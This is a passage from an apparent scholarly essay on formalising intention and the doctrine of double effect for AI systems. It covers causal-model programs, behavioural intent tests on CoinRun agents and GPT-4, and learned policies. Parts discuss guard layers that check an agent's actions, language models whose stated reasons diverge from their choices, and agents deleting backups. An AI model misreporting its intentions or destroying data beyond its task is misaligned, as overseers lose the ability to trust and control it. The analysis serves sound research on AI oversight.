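The total utility must be positive, so only a plan that takes both actions can pass. But another rule forbids any consequence with negative utility from causing one with positive utility. To apply it, the program sets lights_on to "false" and uses the equations to work out everything else. With the lights off, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights being on (−1) is therefore a cause of people being safe (10), so the program rejects the plan.

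The same rule would allow the evacuation by day, when people can see without the lights, if the slides did not also give leaving the house a utility of −1. Because they do, leaving is a means to safety that has negative utility, and the rule would stop a daytime evacuation too.

Dennis and Fisher blame the rule about means, which they say they had not fully grasped. The list of intended consequences would also have caused trouble. Its two entries are that people leave, for the evacuation attempt, and that the lights are on, for turning on the lights. The rules require each action to have an intended consequence with a positive utility and none with a negative one. The lights being on has a negative utility, so turning them on fails both requirements. The evacuation attempt fails the first if people leaving has a utility of zero. A programmer would have to add people's safety to the list for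 both actions.

The authors now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. In that version, lights_on is worth 0 and a new variable, electricity_used, is worth −1. Fixing electricity_used at "false" leaves the lights on in the model, so people still get out. The electricity use therefore counts as a side effect. Once the programmer has corrected the list of intentions, the plan passes with the same total of 9, although the fire and the electricity bill have not changed.

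The deeper mistake was to treat every cost as an evil. The doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is about causing harm. Paying for a train ticket is a means of travelling, but nobody thinks that double effect forbids it. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) has a more suitable example. A care robot gets an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he does, and he becomes healthier. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has a utility of 5, but the rule forbids the lie because the false belief is the means to his health. Many people would agree with that verdict, but the program rejects the evacuation in the same way, because it does not distinguish a −1 for a deception from a −1 for an electricity bill.

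Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to the view, held by some researchers, that a system needs no further checking once users have approved its values. Someone reading these equations and numbers could easily approve them without noticing that they prevent an evacuation. Dennis and Fisher recommend also testing such systems on specific scenarios, such as a fire by day and a fire by night.

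### Two tests for a means

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a different test for whether a harm is a means. Their formal logic has symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their conditions follow Mangan's four, but replace the proportionately grave reason with a numerical threshold for net utility. They also wanted to require that the agent wish it did not have to act, but left this out because it is hard to compute.

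Their test for a means removes the people and things involved in the harm. Let Γ be the formulas that describe the situation, and let Γ₋f be the same formulas without any that mention something involved in effect *f*. Then *f* is a means to a later effect *g* if

Γ ⊢ f and g, but Γ₋f ⊢ not g,

where ⊢ means "lets the program prove". If a stone breaks a window, for example, removing the stone leaves the window whole.

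They ran the program on a trolley heading for two people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill a third person. Diverting it would save the two even if the third person weren't there, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge version, the bystander can save the two only by pushing the third person into the trolley's path. Nothing else would stop the trolley, so his death is a means of saving them. Pushing him failed only the condition about means.

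In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) adapted the causal approach of the 2017 robot program to plans with several steps. A harm is a means if deleting it from one or more steps would prevent the agent from reaching its goal. In their footbridge case, which has five people on the track, pushing the man changes his state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". If the program deletes only that change, the man stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is again a means. The push also fails a second condition, because the modellers gave the act of pushing itself a negative value.

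The two programs agree here only because "dead on the track" is a single fact. Suppose a modeller records the man's position and his death separately, and the trolley stops whenever he is on the track. Deleting his death now leaves his body in the way, so the five survive and his death counts as a side effect. If pushing has no negative value of its own, the plan passes every condition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test still classes the death as a means, because the test removes the man himself. Their solution to this closeness problem resembles Quinn's, since it depends on whether the plan requires the victim rather than whether it requires his death.

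But removing the victim also removes any good the victim does, so the test can count a side effect as a means. Suppose a lifeguard cuts her foot on a rock while running to save a swimmer. Without her the swimmer drowns, so her injury would count as a means of saving him. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is "far from perfect".

| Harm | Test that removes the people and things involved | Test that removes only the harm |
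|---|---|---|
| Man on the side track dies | Side effect | Side effect |
| Pushed man dies, with death and position as one fact | Means | Means |
| Pushed man dies, with death and position as separate facts | Means | Side effect |
| Lifeguard cuts her foot | Means | Side effect |

Removing only the harm also takes a lot of computation when a plan has many steps. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, deleting the light from just one leaves the room lit, so the program must also try deleting both. The number of combinations doubles with each additional occurrence of an effect. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any method is always fast.

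### Intentions written by hand

The smart home's program found a means that its programmers had missed. But these programs calculate from a description that a person wrote, and in the 2019 program that description includes the agent's goal.

Two pilots could carry out the same bombing raid, which destroys a factory and kills the children next door, whose deaths also demoralise the enemy. One pilot aims to destroy the factory and the other to demoralise the enemy. The program classes the deaths as a side effect if the modeller enters "factory destroyed" as the goal, and as a means if the modeller enters "enemy demoralised". The doctrine does require different verdicts on the two pilots, but the program depends on the modeller to supply their aims. The 2017 programs could not distinguish the pilots, because they rule out a harm that causes *any* good effect. They would forbid both raids if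 the modeller counted demoralising the enemy as good.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote down the agent's duty to save the two people and derived its intention from that duty. In their logic, an agent that knows the situation and accepts the duty intends to save them. They would have preferred the agent to work out the duty from more basic premises.

The causal equations can also contain a moral judgement. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) criticises programs that define pulling the lever as killing the man on the side track. If a hitman shoots him before the trolley arrives, such a program still attributes his death to pulling the lever. The paper recommends specifying the lever's effect on the trolley and having the program infer who dies.

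A trained policy's weights don't include a list of intended consequences, and its reward can't substitute for one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagined two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with double effect. They concluded that nobody can verify a complete black box, and that an examiner needs to know at least the system's intentions and prohibitions. Asking the system to state its intentions means relying on it to report them honestly.

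### A checker beside the policy

Defenders of explicit rules answer that the rules do not have to be inside the policy. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed adding a layer that checks an existing system. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a recent design of this kind. In one of its examples, a patient tells an AI therapist that he is going to the park to hurt himself, and asks it not to intervene. A neural module can estimate the danger and propose a phone call to report it. A separate guard then uses explicit rules to check whether the call is permissible.

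Such a guard can stop a bad action without any information about why the policy chose it. For the disk-cleaning agent, a plain prohibition on deleting any volume with a backup attached would be enough. To apply double effect, the checker would also need information about which losses matter, how much, what causes them and what the agent is trying to achieve. In the PocketOS case, a checker would have missed the danger unless someone had specified that deleting a volume at Railway also erased the backups.

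The operator could at least supply the assigned goal, freeing space. The checker could then reject Agent M's plan, because losing the backup is what frees the space. It would class the loss in Agent S's plan as a side effect and test whether the benefit was proportionate. But if Agent E deleted the same temporary volume *in order to* destroy the backup, the checker would receive the same command and assigned goal, so it would treat Agent E exactly like Agent S. Because the checker cannot detect what the policy is pursuing, it can only judge whether a command is acceptable for the task, which may be all that Scanlon would require of it.

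### Language models and double effect

Few researchers built such programs. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed 60 works on ethical principles in computing and listed only three that put double effect into practice. Recent work on trained systems mostly tests simpler rules.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small grid worlds for agents that learn from reward. In one, an agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one person in front of it. The designers can rank a rule against harmful pushing above a rule to minimise deaths, with weights of 200 and 1. Under the paper's formula, diverting the trolley then scores 0.997 out of 1, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. The formula works on any trained policy because it scores conduct and needs no list of intentions. For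 the same reason, it cannot distinguish a fatal push meant to stop the trolley from one meant to clear a path.

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to language models. They gave 90 written dilemmas to ten models with at most 26 billion parameters each. Without instructions, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm before reducing total harm. The researchers then put a ranked list of rules in the prompt and measured how well the models followed it. Average scores ranged from 0.841 to 0.924 out of 1.

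A ban on direct harm often gives the same verdict as double effect, but it is a different rule. If a bystander opens a trapdoor from a distance to drop a man in front of the trolley, the man's death is as much a means as if the bystander had pushed him. A model that ruled out only the push would be responding to physical contact. The researchers also supplied the ranking, so the results measure how well models follow a stated order of priorities, not whether the models can work out which harms are means.

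In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), people judged a harm less permissible and more intended when it was a necessary means than when it was a side effect. The permissibility judgements of GPT-4 and Claude 2, two models of the time, correlated with theirs. But GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing means from side effects when the researchers asked it to write both kinds of case together.

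A language model that classifies harms for a checker may also share a human bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested three families of models for the pattern Knobe found in his chairman story. The models rated good and bad side effects about equally intentional before fine-tuning, but were much more likely to call the bad ones intentional afterwards. This bias would distort a double-effect test, much as it may distort a jury's finding of intention.

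A model could instead list its intended consequences before acting. But *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 language models with the actions they chose, and found that some models gave sophisticated justifications for choices that reflected much cruder moral reasoning. A checker that relied on the model's list might approve a plan because of a stated purpose that had little to do with why the model chose it.

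## A coin, a banana and an ambulance: testing trained systems for intended outcomes

An examiner may be able to find a trained policy's intentions by experiment, though nobody can read them off its weights. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapted Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition for this purpose. In their version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

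In the main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage 20 and the car nothing. Burning the garage is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, which is more than 80, so Bob intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and Bob would still burn it, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

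The main change is that the definition now applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the algorithm scores even higher. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible, so the algorithm would intend the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, the one case in which its choice of video makes no difference. Under the revised definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in circumstances where its choice brings this about.

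As in Ashton's definition, intent depends on the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues borrow a story about a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

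### Inferring intention from conduct

An examiner usually doesn't know a trained system's beliefs or utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The examiner watches what the system does, fixes an outcome at the value the system's actions would have produced, and watches again. If the system now acts differently, it intended that outcome. As in the original definition, a minimality condition excludes outcomes that play no part in the change. This resembles Bratman's point that the terror bomber turns round if the school survives.

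A theorem links the two versions. Let π be the policy the agent normally follows and π′ the one it adopts once the examiner has fixed the outcome. U is expected utility in the normal environment, and U_fixed is expected utility with the outcome fixed. Fixing an outcome at the value π would have given it makes no difference to π, so

U_fixed(π) = U(π).

If the agent did not intend the outcome, π′ is still worse than π after the change:

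U(π) > U_fixed(π′).

Together these give U_fixed(π) > U_fixed(π′), so an agent that always chooses the best policy would not have switched to π′. If it did switch, it must have intended the outcome.

The proof also covers the converse. If the agent intended the outcome, some alternative becomes at least as good as π once the outcome is fixed. An optimal agent will switch if the alternative is better, but it might stay with π if the two are equally good. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent follows π only when π is strictly better.

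The larger assumption is *robust optimality*, meaning that the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention. No real system does this. Ward and colleagues argue that OpenAI's GPT-4, which they tested, comes close enough because it adapts to changes in its prompt and performs many different tasks fairly well. The maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues give a reason for caution, at least about small models. They estimated how much value a model lost by not choosing the best move given its own apparent beliefs and preferences. The average loss was 0.467 before the model reasoned and 0.268 afterwards. The estimate is rough, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves in unfamiliar positions.

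Without robust optimality, the behavioural test attributes intent to too many systems. A thermostat would count as intending the room to be warm, because it turns the heating off if someone else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

### The coin

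CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. Lauro di Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained on these levels learned to run to the end, and ignored the coin when they put it somewhere else.

Ward and colleagues applied their test to this result. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, guaranteeing that the agent would get it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end when a coin was directly in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

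Strictly, an examiner should also check whether the coin explains the agent's conduct only in combination with other reasons. Ward and colleagues considered it infeasible to check every combination. Their result shows that the coin was not a sufficient reason.

Both agents were rewarded for collecting coins, and on the standard levels an observer could not have told them apart. This is a problem for anyone who infers a system's intention from its training objective. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing legal culpability in AI systems, treats an algorithm's objective function as an especially direct sign of its purpose. By that standard, both agents intended to get the coin. The objective is better evidence of what the *developer* wanted, and developers and deployers are the people the proposal aims to hold culpable. It also suggests that a broad objective, such as maximising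 user engagement at all costs, may point to recklessness or negligence when harm is foreseeable.

### The ambulance and the banana

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing its prompts. In one conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to try self-treatment. The researchers then added to the prompt that an ambulance was already on the way. This time GPT-4 recommended chewing an aspirin, unless the user was allergic. On the behavioural test, the change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek medical help.

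This is weak evidence by itself. Almost any added sentence may change a language model's answer, and the model may give two different answers to the same prompt. A better experiment would repeat each prompt many times and include a control, such as "My neighbour is here with me", which adds a fact without guaranteeing medical help.

The banana experiment did have a control. The researchers told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice. If the user mentioned an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting at a banana. So it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple", and its response to the apple shows that it was not just reacting to the name of a fruit.

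In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. After the user said "monkey", it went back to asking about the fruit. It had treated "monkey" as a means, which also counts as intended under the test. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the information that made "monkey" useful, so this case was easier than that of a harmful policy whose goal nobody knows.

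### The translation

The last demonstration gave a doubtful result. At a user's request, GPT-4 translated a French text into English. The text was a set of instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. When the researchers repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because fixing the outcome "the user knows how to make C-4" changed GPT-4's behavior, the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives.

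Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the added sentence named the explosive. If so, it resembles the man who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the test wrongly attributes the intention to it. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start. Its developers had trained it to be both helpful and harmless, and the explicit mention of C-4 may have made harmlessness count for more. On that reading, teaching the user may have been intentional.

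The second conclusion seems too strong. Even if GPT-4 understood the text, it may have been trying only to provide a translation, with the user's new knowledge as a foreseen side effect. On both readings, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. It either gave GPT-4 new information or changed its priorities. An examiner could check this by adding a sentence that mentions C-4 but does not claim that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not be needed to explain the refusal. The examiner could also ask GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the French text was about. A correct answer would make it less likely that GPT-4 had failed to recognise the instructions, though it would show only elicited foresight.

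Each GPT-4 result is a single demonstration on a model that OpenAI released in 2023. The results show how to apply the definition, but not how often it gives the right answer or what a current model would do.

### The intention quotient

Another approach compares what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done to bring about an outcome. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, used *probabilistic model checking*, a method for calculating exact probabilities in a model of an environment. Let P_max be the highest probability of the outcome that any allowed policy could achieve, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the probability under the agent's own policy. The *intention quotient* is

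(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring about the outcome, and 0 if it does as much as possible to avoid it. The denominator, P_max − P_min, is the agent's *scope of agency*. If this is small, the outcome hardly depends on what the agent does, and the quotient means little.

In their example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The quotient for the collision was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18. The researchers had set minimums of 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for the scope of agency before they would count the results as evidence of intention. They therefore generated 20 variations with, for example, a drier road, no truck or a less cautious pedestrian. Over all 21 scenes, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, so they concluded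 that the car showed evidence of intending to hit the pedestrian. This conclusion was correct. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* that he and his colleagues had programmed this car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A car that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, and a cautious one scored 0.14.

But a side effect can produce a high quotient too. On the night of the fire, Bob did what was most likely to destroy Alice's car, so his quotient for destroying it is 1. An examiner would have to add a scene in which the car is parked down the street and Bob could burn it but doesn't. His quotient in that scene is 0. If the scope of agency is the same in both scenes, the average is 0.5, about the same as for the driver who ignored the pedestrian. A middling score may therefore come from someone who never considered the harm or from someone who knew it was certain.

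The quotient also leaves out what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads 30 on speed-limit signs as 80, and so speeds up in low-speed areas. The car would show evidence of intentional speeding even though it is trying to keep to the limit. He replies that for other road users such a systematic fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a human driver who made the same mistake would have a defence under a subjective test of intention.

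### Why conduct does not reveal an indifferent agent's foresight

Ward and colleagues state that their definition captures direct intent and excludes side effects. It correctly implies that the loss of Alice's car was not Bob's aim, but a court could still convict him on the basis of oblique intent if he foresaw that loss as virtually certain. The behavioural test can't show whether he did, even if the examiner tries every intervention the test allows.

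Compare the Bob who knows that the fire will destroy the car, and does not care, with a Bob who has never thought about the car. For either of them, the value of an action is

(value of everything else) + w × P(car destroyed | action),

where w is how much the loss of the car matters to him and P is his own estimate of its probability. If w is 0, the second term is always 0, whether P is 0 or 1. His foresight has no effect on his choice, so no observation of his choices can reveal it. The examiner has to change w. The last row of the table does this by making Bob pay 90 if the car is destroyed.

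| Change to the situation | Bob knows the car will burn and does not care | Bob has never thought about the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starts the fire | Starts the fire |
| The insurer will pay anyway | Does not start it | Does not start it |
| The car will be destroyed anyway | Starts the fire | Starts the fire |
| Someone has moved the car to safety | Starts the fire | Starts the fire |
| Bob must pay 90 if the car is destroyed | Does not start it, because 80 − 90 = −10 | Starts the fire, because he expects to keep the 80 |

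A third Bob might regret losing the car, but not enough to give up the money. If he values the car at 30, the fire is still worth 80 − 30 = 50 to him, and he acts like the other two in the first four rows.

Assuming robust optimality does not help, because an agent can be optimal and know nothing about the harm it causes, as long as that harm does not affect its utility. The Bob who has never thought about the car still makes the best choice in each of the first four rows, because the car does not affect what he gets.

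Ward and colleagues support their use of the behavioural test with a result from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The paper proves that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an observer who sees an agent's optimal choices under enough changes to its environment can reconstruct the causes and effects involved. But the reconstruction covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, and Alice's car does not influence hers. The theorem also excludes problems in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment, so it applies to a system that classifies photographs, for instance, but not to a man who starts a fire.

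### What a test of foresight would have to vary

A test of foresight has to make the side effect matter to the agent. An examiner could gradually raise the sum Bob must pay if the car is destroyed, and note when he gives up the fire. If he gives it up at 80, he thinks the loss is certain. If he gives it up only at 160, he thinks its probability is one half, because 160 × 0.5 = 80. This assumes he doesn't otherwise care about the car. If he also regretted the loss, he would give up the fire at a lower sum and seem more certain of the loss than he was.

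Mentioning the charge might also make Bob think of the car for the first time, much as the added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to the explosive. The examiner can control for this by keeping the charge in place and moving the car. If Bob refuses to start the fire only when the car is next to the garage, the mention of the car cannot be the whole explanation, and he must be using its position to predict what will happen. An examiner could test the disk-cleaning agent in the same way, by telling it that lost backups count against it and comparing what it does on volumes with and without an attached backup.

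Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how much an examiner can learn by varying goals. They consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions, and offer it a choice between two goals that it cannot pursue together. A competent agent will pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice reveals something about the probabilities encoded in its policy. With enough such choices, an examiner can estimate the probability that a given action will have a given result. If the true probability is P and the agent can carry out sequences of n sub-goals without ever doing worse than the best possible agent, the error is at most

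√(2P(1 − P) / (n − 1)).

For a result with a probability of 0.99 and an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, the error bound is about 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish a virtual certainty from a substantial risk. But the theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment. The paper also proves that no such procedure works on an agent that is competent only at achieving immediate results.

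Examiners can vary the questions and bets they give a language model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a game is secretly a werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked 16 questions about each case. Models had to state a probability in some questions and make a decision or accept a bet in others. If a model has a stable belief about a case, a single number should predict all its answers. For the most capable models, this number predicted answers well, typically putting 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order. Weaker models were much less consistent. The probabilities that capable models stated were fairly good measures of the underlying belief.

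An examiner could adapt this method to test for virtual certainty. Suppose a bet wins 1 point if deleting a volume erases a backup and loses 99 if the backup survives. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of erasure is above 0.99. If a model accepts the bet, gives a similar probability when asked, and protects backups when they count towards its score, it probably has the information that the backup will be lost. Smolin and Wilder's tests did not cover this kind of foresight, because the models had to judge facts that their own actions did not cause.

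The timing of the questions also matters. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, then split each run into several copies and questioned the copies separately. They found that the models' beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning. To find out what an agent foresaw when it deleted a volume, an examiner should therefore copy the run just before the deletion and question the copy, because a fresh run of the same model may have a different belief. The copy's answer is still only elicited foresight, meaning what the agent predicts when asked.

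An examiner could also look inside the system. Before the model in Okcu and colleagues' maze started to reason, probes could detect from its activations, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether it was carrying the key. But editing activations during the reasoning gave the researchers only limited control over its moves. This may not matter for oblique intent, because a person who foresees a death and does not care is not influenced by that foresight either. However, it means an examiner cannot confirm an indifferent agent's foresight by showing that it changed what the agent did.

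Tests that change the stakes work best on systems that accept instructions. The CoinRun agents do not, so an examiner would have to retrain one with a different reward to attach stakes to a side effect. Retraining might teach the agent to predict the side effect, and the examiner would then be testing a different policy from the one that caused the harm.

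## An agent that learns without a model: can it foresee?

Raising the stakes can reveal an indifferent agent's foresight only if the agent has some. Many policies are trained by methods that don't require them to predict what will happen next. A small example shows how much such a policy can learn about a harm it causes.

A robot earns 10 points for reaching a door and loses 1 point per step. The short route takes three steps, and on the second the robot knocks over a vase. The clear route takes five steps and breaks nothing. At first the designers leave the vase out of the scoring. They use *Q-learning*, in which the robot stores a number Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each position *s*. The number estimates how many points are still to come if the robot takes that action and then does as well as it can. After each step the robot adjusts it:

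Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the score for the step, s′ is the new position, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there, and α is a step size.

The last step of the short route earns 10 − 1 = 9. If α is 0.5 and the estimates start at zero, the first visit raises the estimate for this step to 4.5 and the second to 6.75, and it gradually approaches 9. The estimates for the two earlier steps settle at 8 and 7. The estimate for the first step of the clear route settles at 5, so the trained robot takes the short route and breaks the vase, though it would have learned the same estimates in a hall with no vase.

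If the designers deduct 1 point for a breakage, the short route is worth 6, the same as a harmless route of four steps. An examiner can learn a little more by comparing the estimates along the route, which are now 6, 7 and 9. The jump of 2 shows that the second step loses the robot an extra point, but the loss could equally come from a thick carpet that drains the battery. If the designers deduct 3 points, the short route is worth only 4 and the robot takes the clear one. The harm has then changed what the robot does, but the robot has stored only a lower number.

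Q-learning is *model-free*. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model-free agent learns the best actions directly from interaction, without a separate model of its environment. A *model-based* agent also learns what its actions lead to. For the second step it might store the prediction "next square, vase broken", which an examiner could read. But if the model predicts only the robot's position, it can be right about every step and contain nothing about breakages.

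*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent with readable predictions. One component predicts what the agent would observe after each action it is considering, and another estimates the value of each predicted result. The predictions were exactly right for 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. Such an agent might reliably predict the loss of a vase in plain view but fail to predict the loss of one behind a door.

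Some agents use a model only during training. In Dyna, an early model-based method, a model generates simulated experience for the policy to learn from. The trained policy may not use the model when it acts. A prediction that a step would break a vase could help shape the policy during training but play no part when the agent takes that step months later.

### Habits and sleepwalkers

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a model-free agent can act intentionally. They compare its behaviour to what Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast and intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow and analytical System 2. A trained policy responds to a situation with the action that experience has attached to it, much as a practised driver changes gear. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists dispute the division into two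 systems, so the comparison gives no scientific support to the claim that the agent acts intentionally.

Their philosophical support comes from work on habit. Donald Davidson denied that people deliberate every time they act intentionally. Markus Schlosser argued that a habitual action can be intentional if an intention guides it and the person could become conscious of that intention. A commuter who turns left at the usual corner while thinking about lunch still turns left intentionally.

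Ashton and Franklin then consider the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Reward could stand in for wanting. Training makes an action more likely because that action has led to reward, and this could stand in for the belief and its influence. They admit this may stretch "belief" too far, and turn to another of Duff's tests. In this test, people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. For an agent that stores values, failure could mean scoring less than it expected.

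The robot passes this test for the door. If someone has locked the door, the last step brings −1 instead of the expected 9, a shortfall of 10. If the vase survives, a robot trained without a penalty scores what it expected, and one trained with a penalty of 1 scores a point more than it expected. By this test, the robot intends to reach the door but not to break the vase. That seems right, but the test covers only direct intent.

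On Schlosser's account, a person must also have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if the particular action is automatic. The robot does not obviously meet this condition, because its designers chose the reward and it never made a decision like the commuter's original choice of route. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it.

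They have a practical reason for wanting to find intention somewhere. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and competition law often forbids conduct intended to drive rivals out of business. If algorithms could not have intentions, such laws would be unenforceable when an algorithm did the deceiving or set the prices.

Ashton and Franklin think the defence of provocation is a closer match for a model-free agent than *automatism* is. Automatism protects people who were unaware of what they were doing, such as someone who does in their sleep what would otherwise be a crime. If a model-free agent were an automaton in this sense, it could not act intentionally, but Ashton and Franklin argue that a sleepwalker doesn't fit either system of thinking. Provocation covers people who reasonably lose control for a moment. It typically applies only to murder, and it reduces guilt without removing it.

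English courts have also refused to treat inattention as automatism. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver hit a stationary van on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert witness said the monotonous road had put him in a state of "driving without awareness". The Court of Appeal held that automatism requires a total loss of voluntary control, which the driver had not suffered. The robot is more like the lorry driver than the sleepwalker, because its movements respond to where it is. But that would show only that the robot was acting, not that it foresaw the results, just as the driver's control of the steering wheel did not show that he had foreseen the crash.

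### Appreciating the harm at the time

Oblique intent is harder than direct intent to attribute to an agent that acts from habit. Ashton and Franklin's argument relies on reward to supply an aim, but the robot was not aiming at the vase. *Woollin* requires that the robot appreciated, as it took the step, that the vase was virtually certain to break. Ashton and Franklin accept that a model-free agent cannot predict what its action will change, and Ashton's earlier account of oblique intent requires the agent to use a causal model. On this view, the robot would not obliquely intend the damage even if it broke vases repeatedly.

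People also stop thinking about the side effects of their routines, as a defender of intention in habits might reply. A man who cuts across his neighbour's lawn every morning may no longer think about the grass, yet he knows that he is ruining it. He once noticed the damage and could still describe it, whereas a robot whose training did not penalise breakages has nothing comparable to recall.

Ashton and Franklin's suggestion about the training environment could supply the missing fact. The training records may show that the vase broke on every run by the short route, so anyone who read them would know what the policy was going to do. But the robot does not have the records when it acts. They are good evidence of what its developers could have foreseen, and they would support a finding about the robot only if its weights had retained the relevant information.

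### What a competent agent must have learned

That information may have survived even if nobody designed the agent to make predictions. Several theorems show that agents with certain abilities must have learned how their environment works, whatever their design. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem covers agents that keep choosing well when someone changes their environment and tells them what changed. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms.

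The proof recovers this knowledge from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program must say whether a road is icy, and scores 1 if it is right. Ice forms on 80 per cent of freezing nights and never on warmer ones. An examiner hides the thermometer and tells the program that the night is freezing with probability *q*. The best answer changes to "icy" when 0.8*q* exceeds 0.5, that is, when *q* exceeds 0.625. If the program switches there, the examiner can calculate the probability of ice on a freezing night as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, although the program has never stated it.

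Richens and Everitt also proved a version for imperfect agents, in which the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Both versions assume that the agent's actions don't change its environment, so neither covers the robot, whose steps do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed that assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. But the 2024 theorem also doesn't cover a vase that the robot can break without losing points, for the same reason that it doesn't cover Alice's car.

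The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. To estimate how often an action breaks a vase, an examiner could give the agent the goal of committing to either "at most *k* breakages" or "more than *k*" and then trying the action ten times. Suppose the true probability of a breakage is 0.9. The chance of at most eight breakages is about 0.26, so for *k* = 8 a competent agent commits to "more". The chance of at most nine is about 0.65, so for *k* = 9 it commits to "at most". The examiner can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 0.9.

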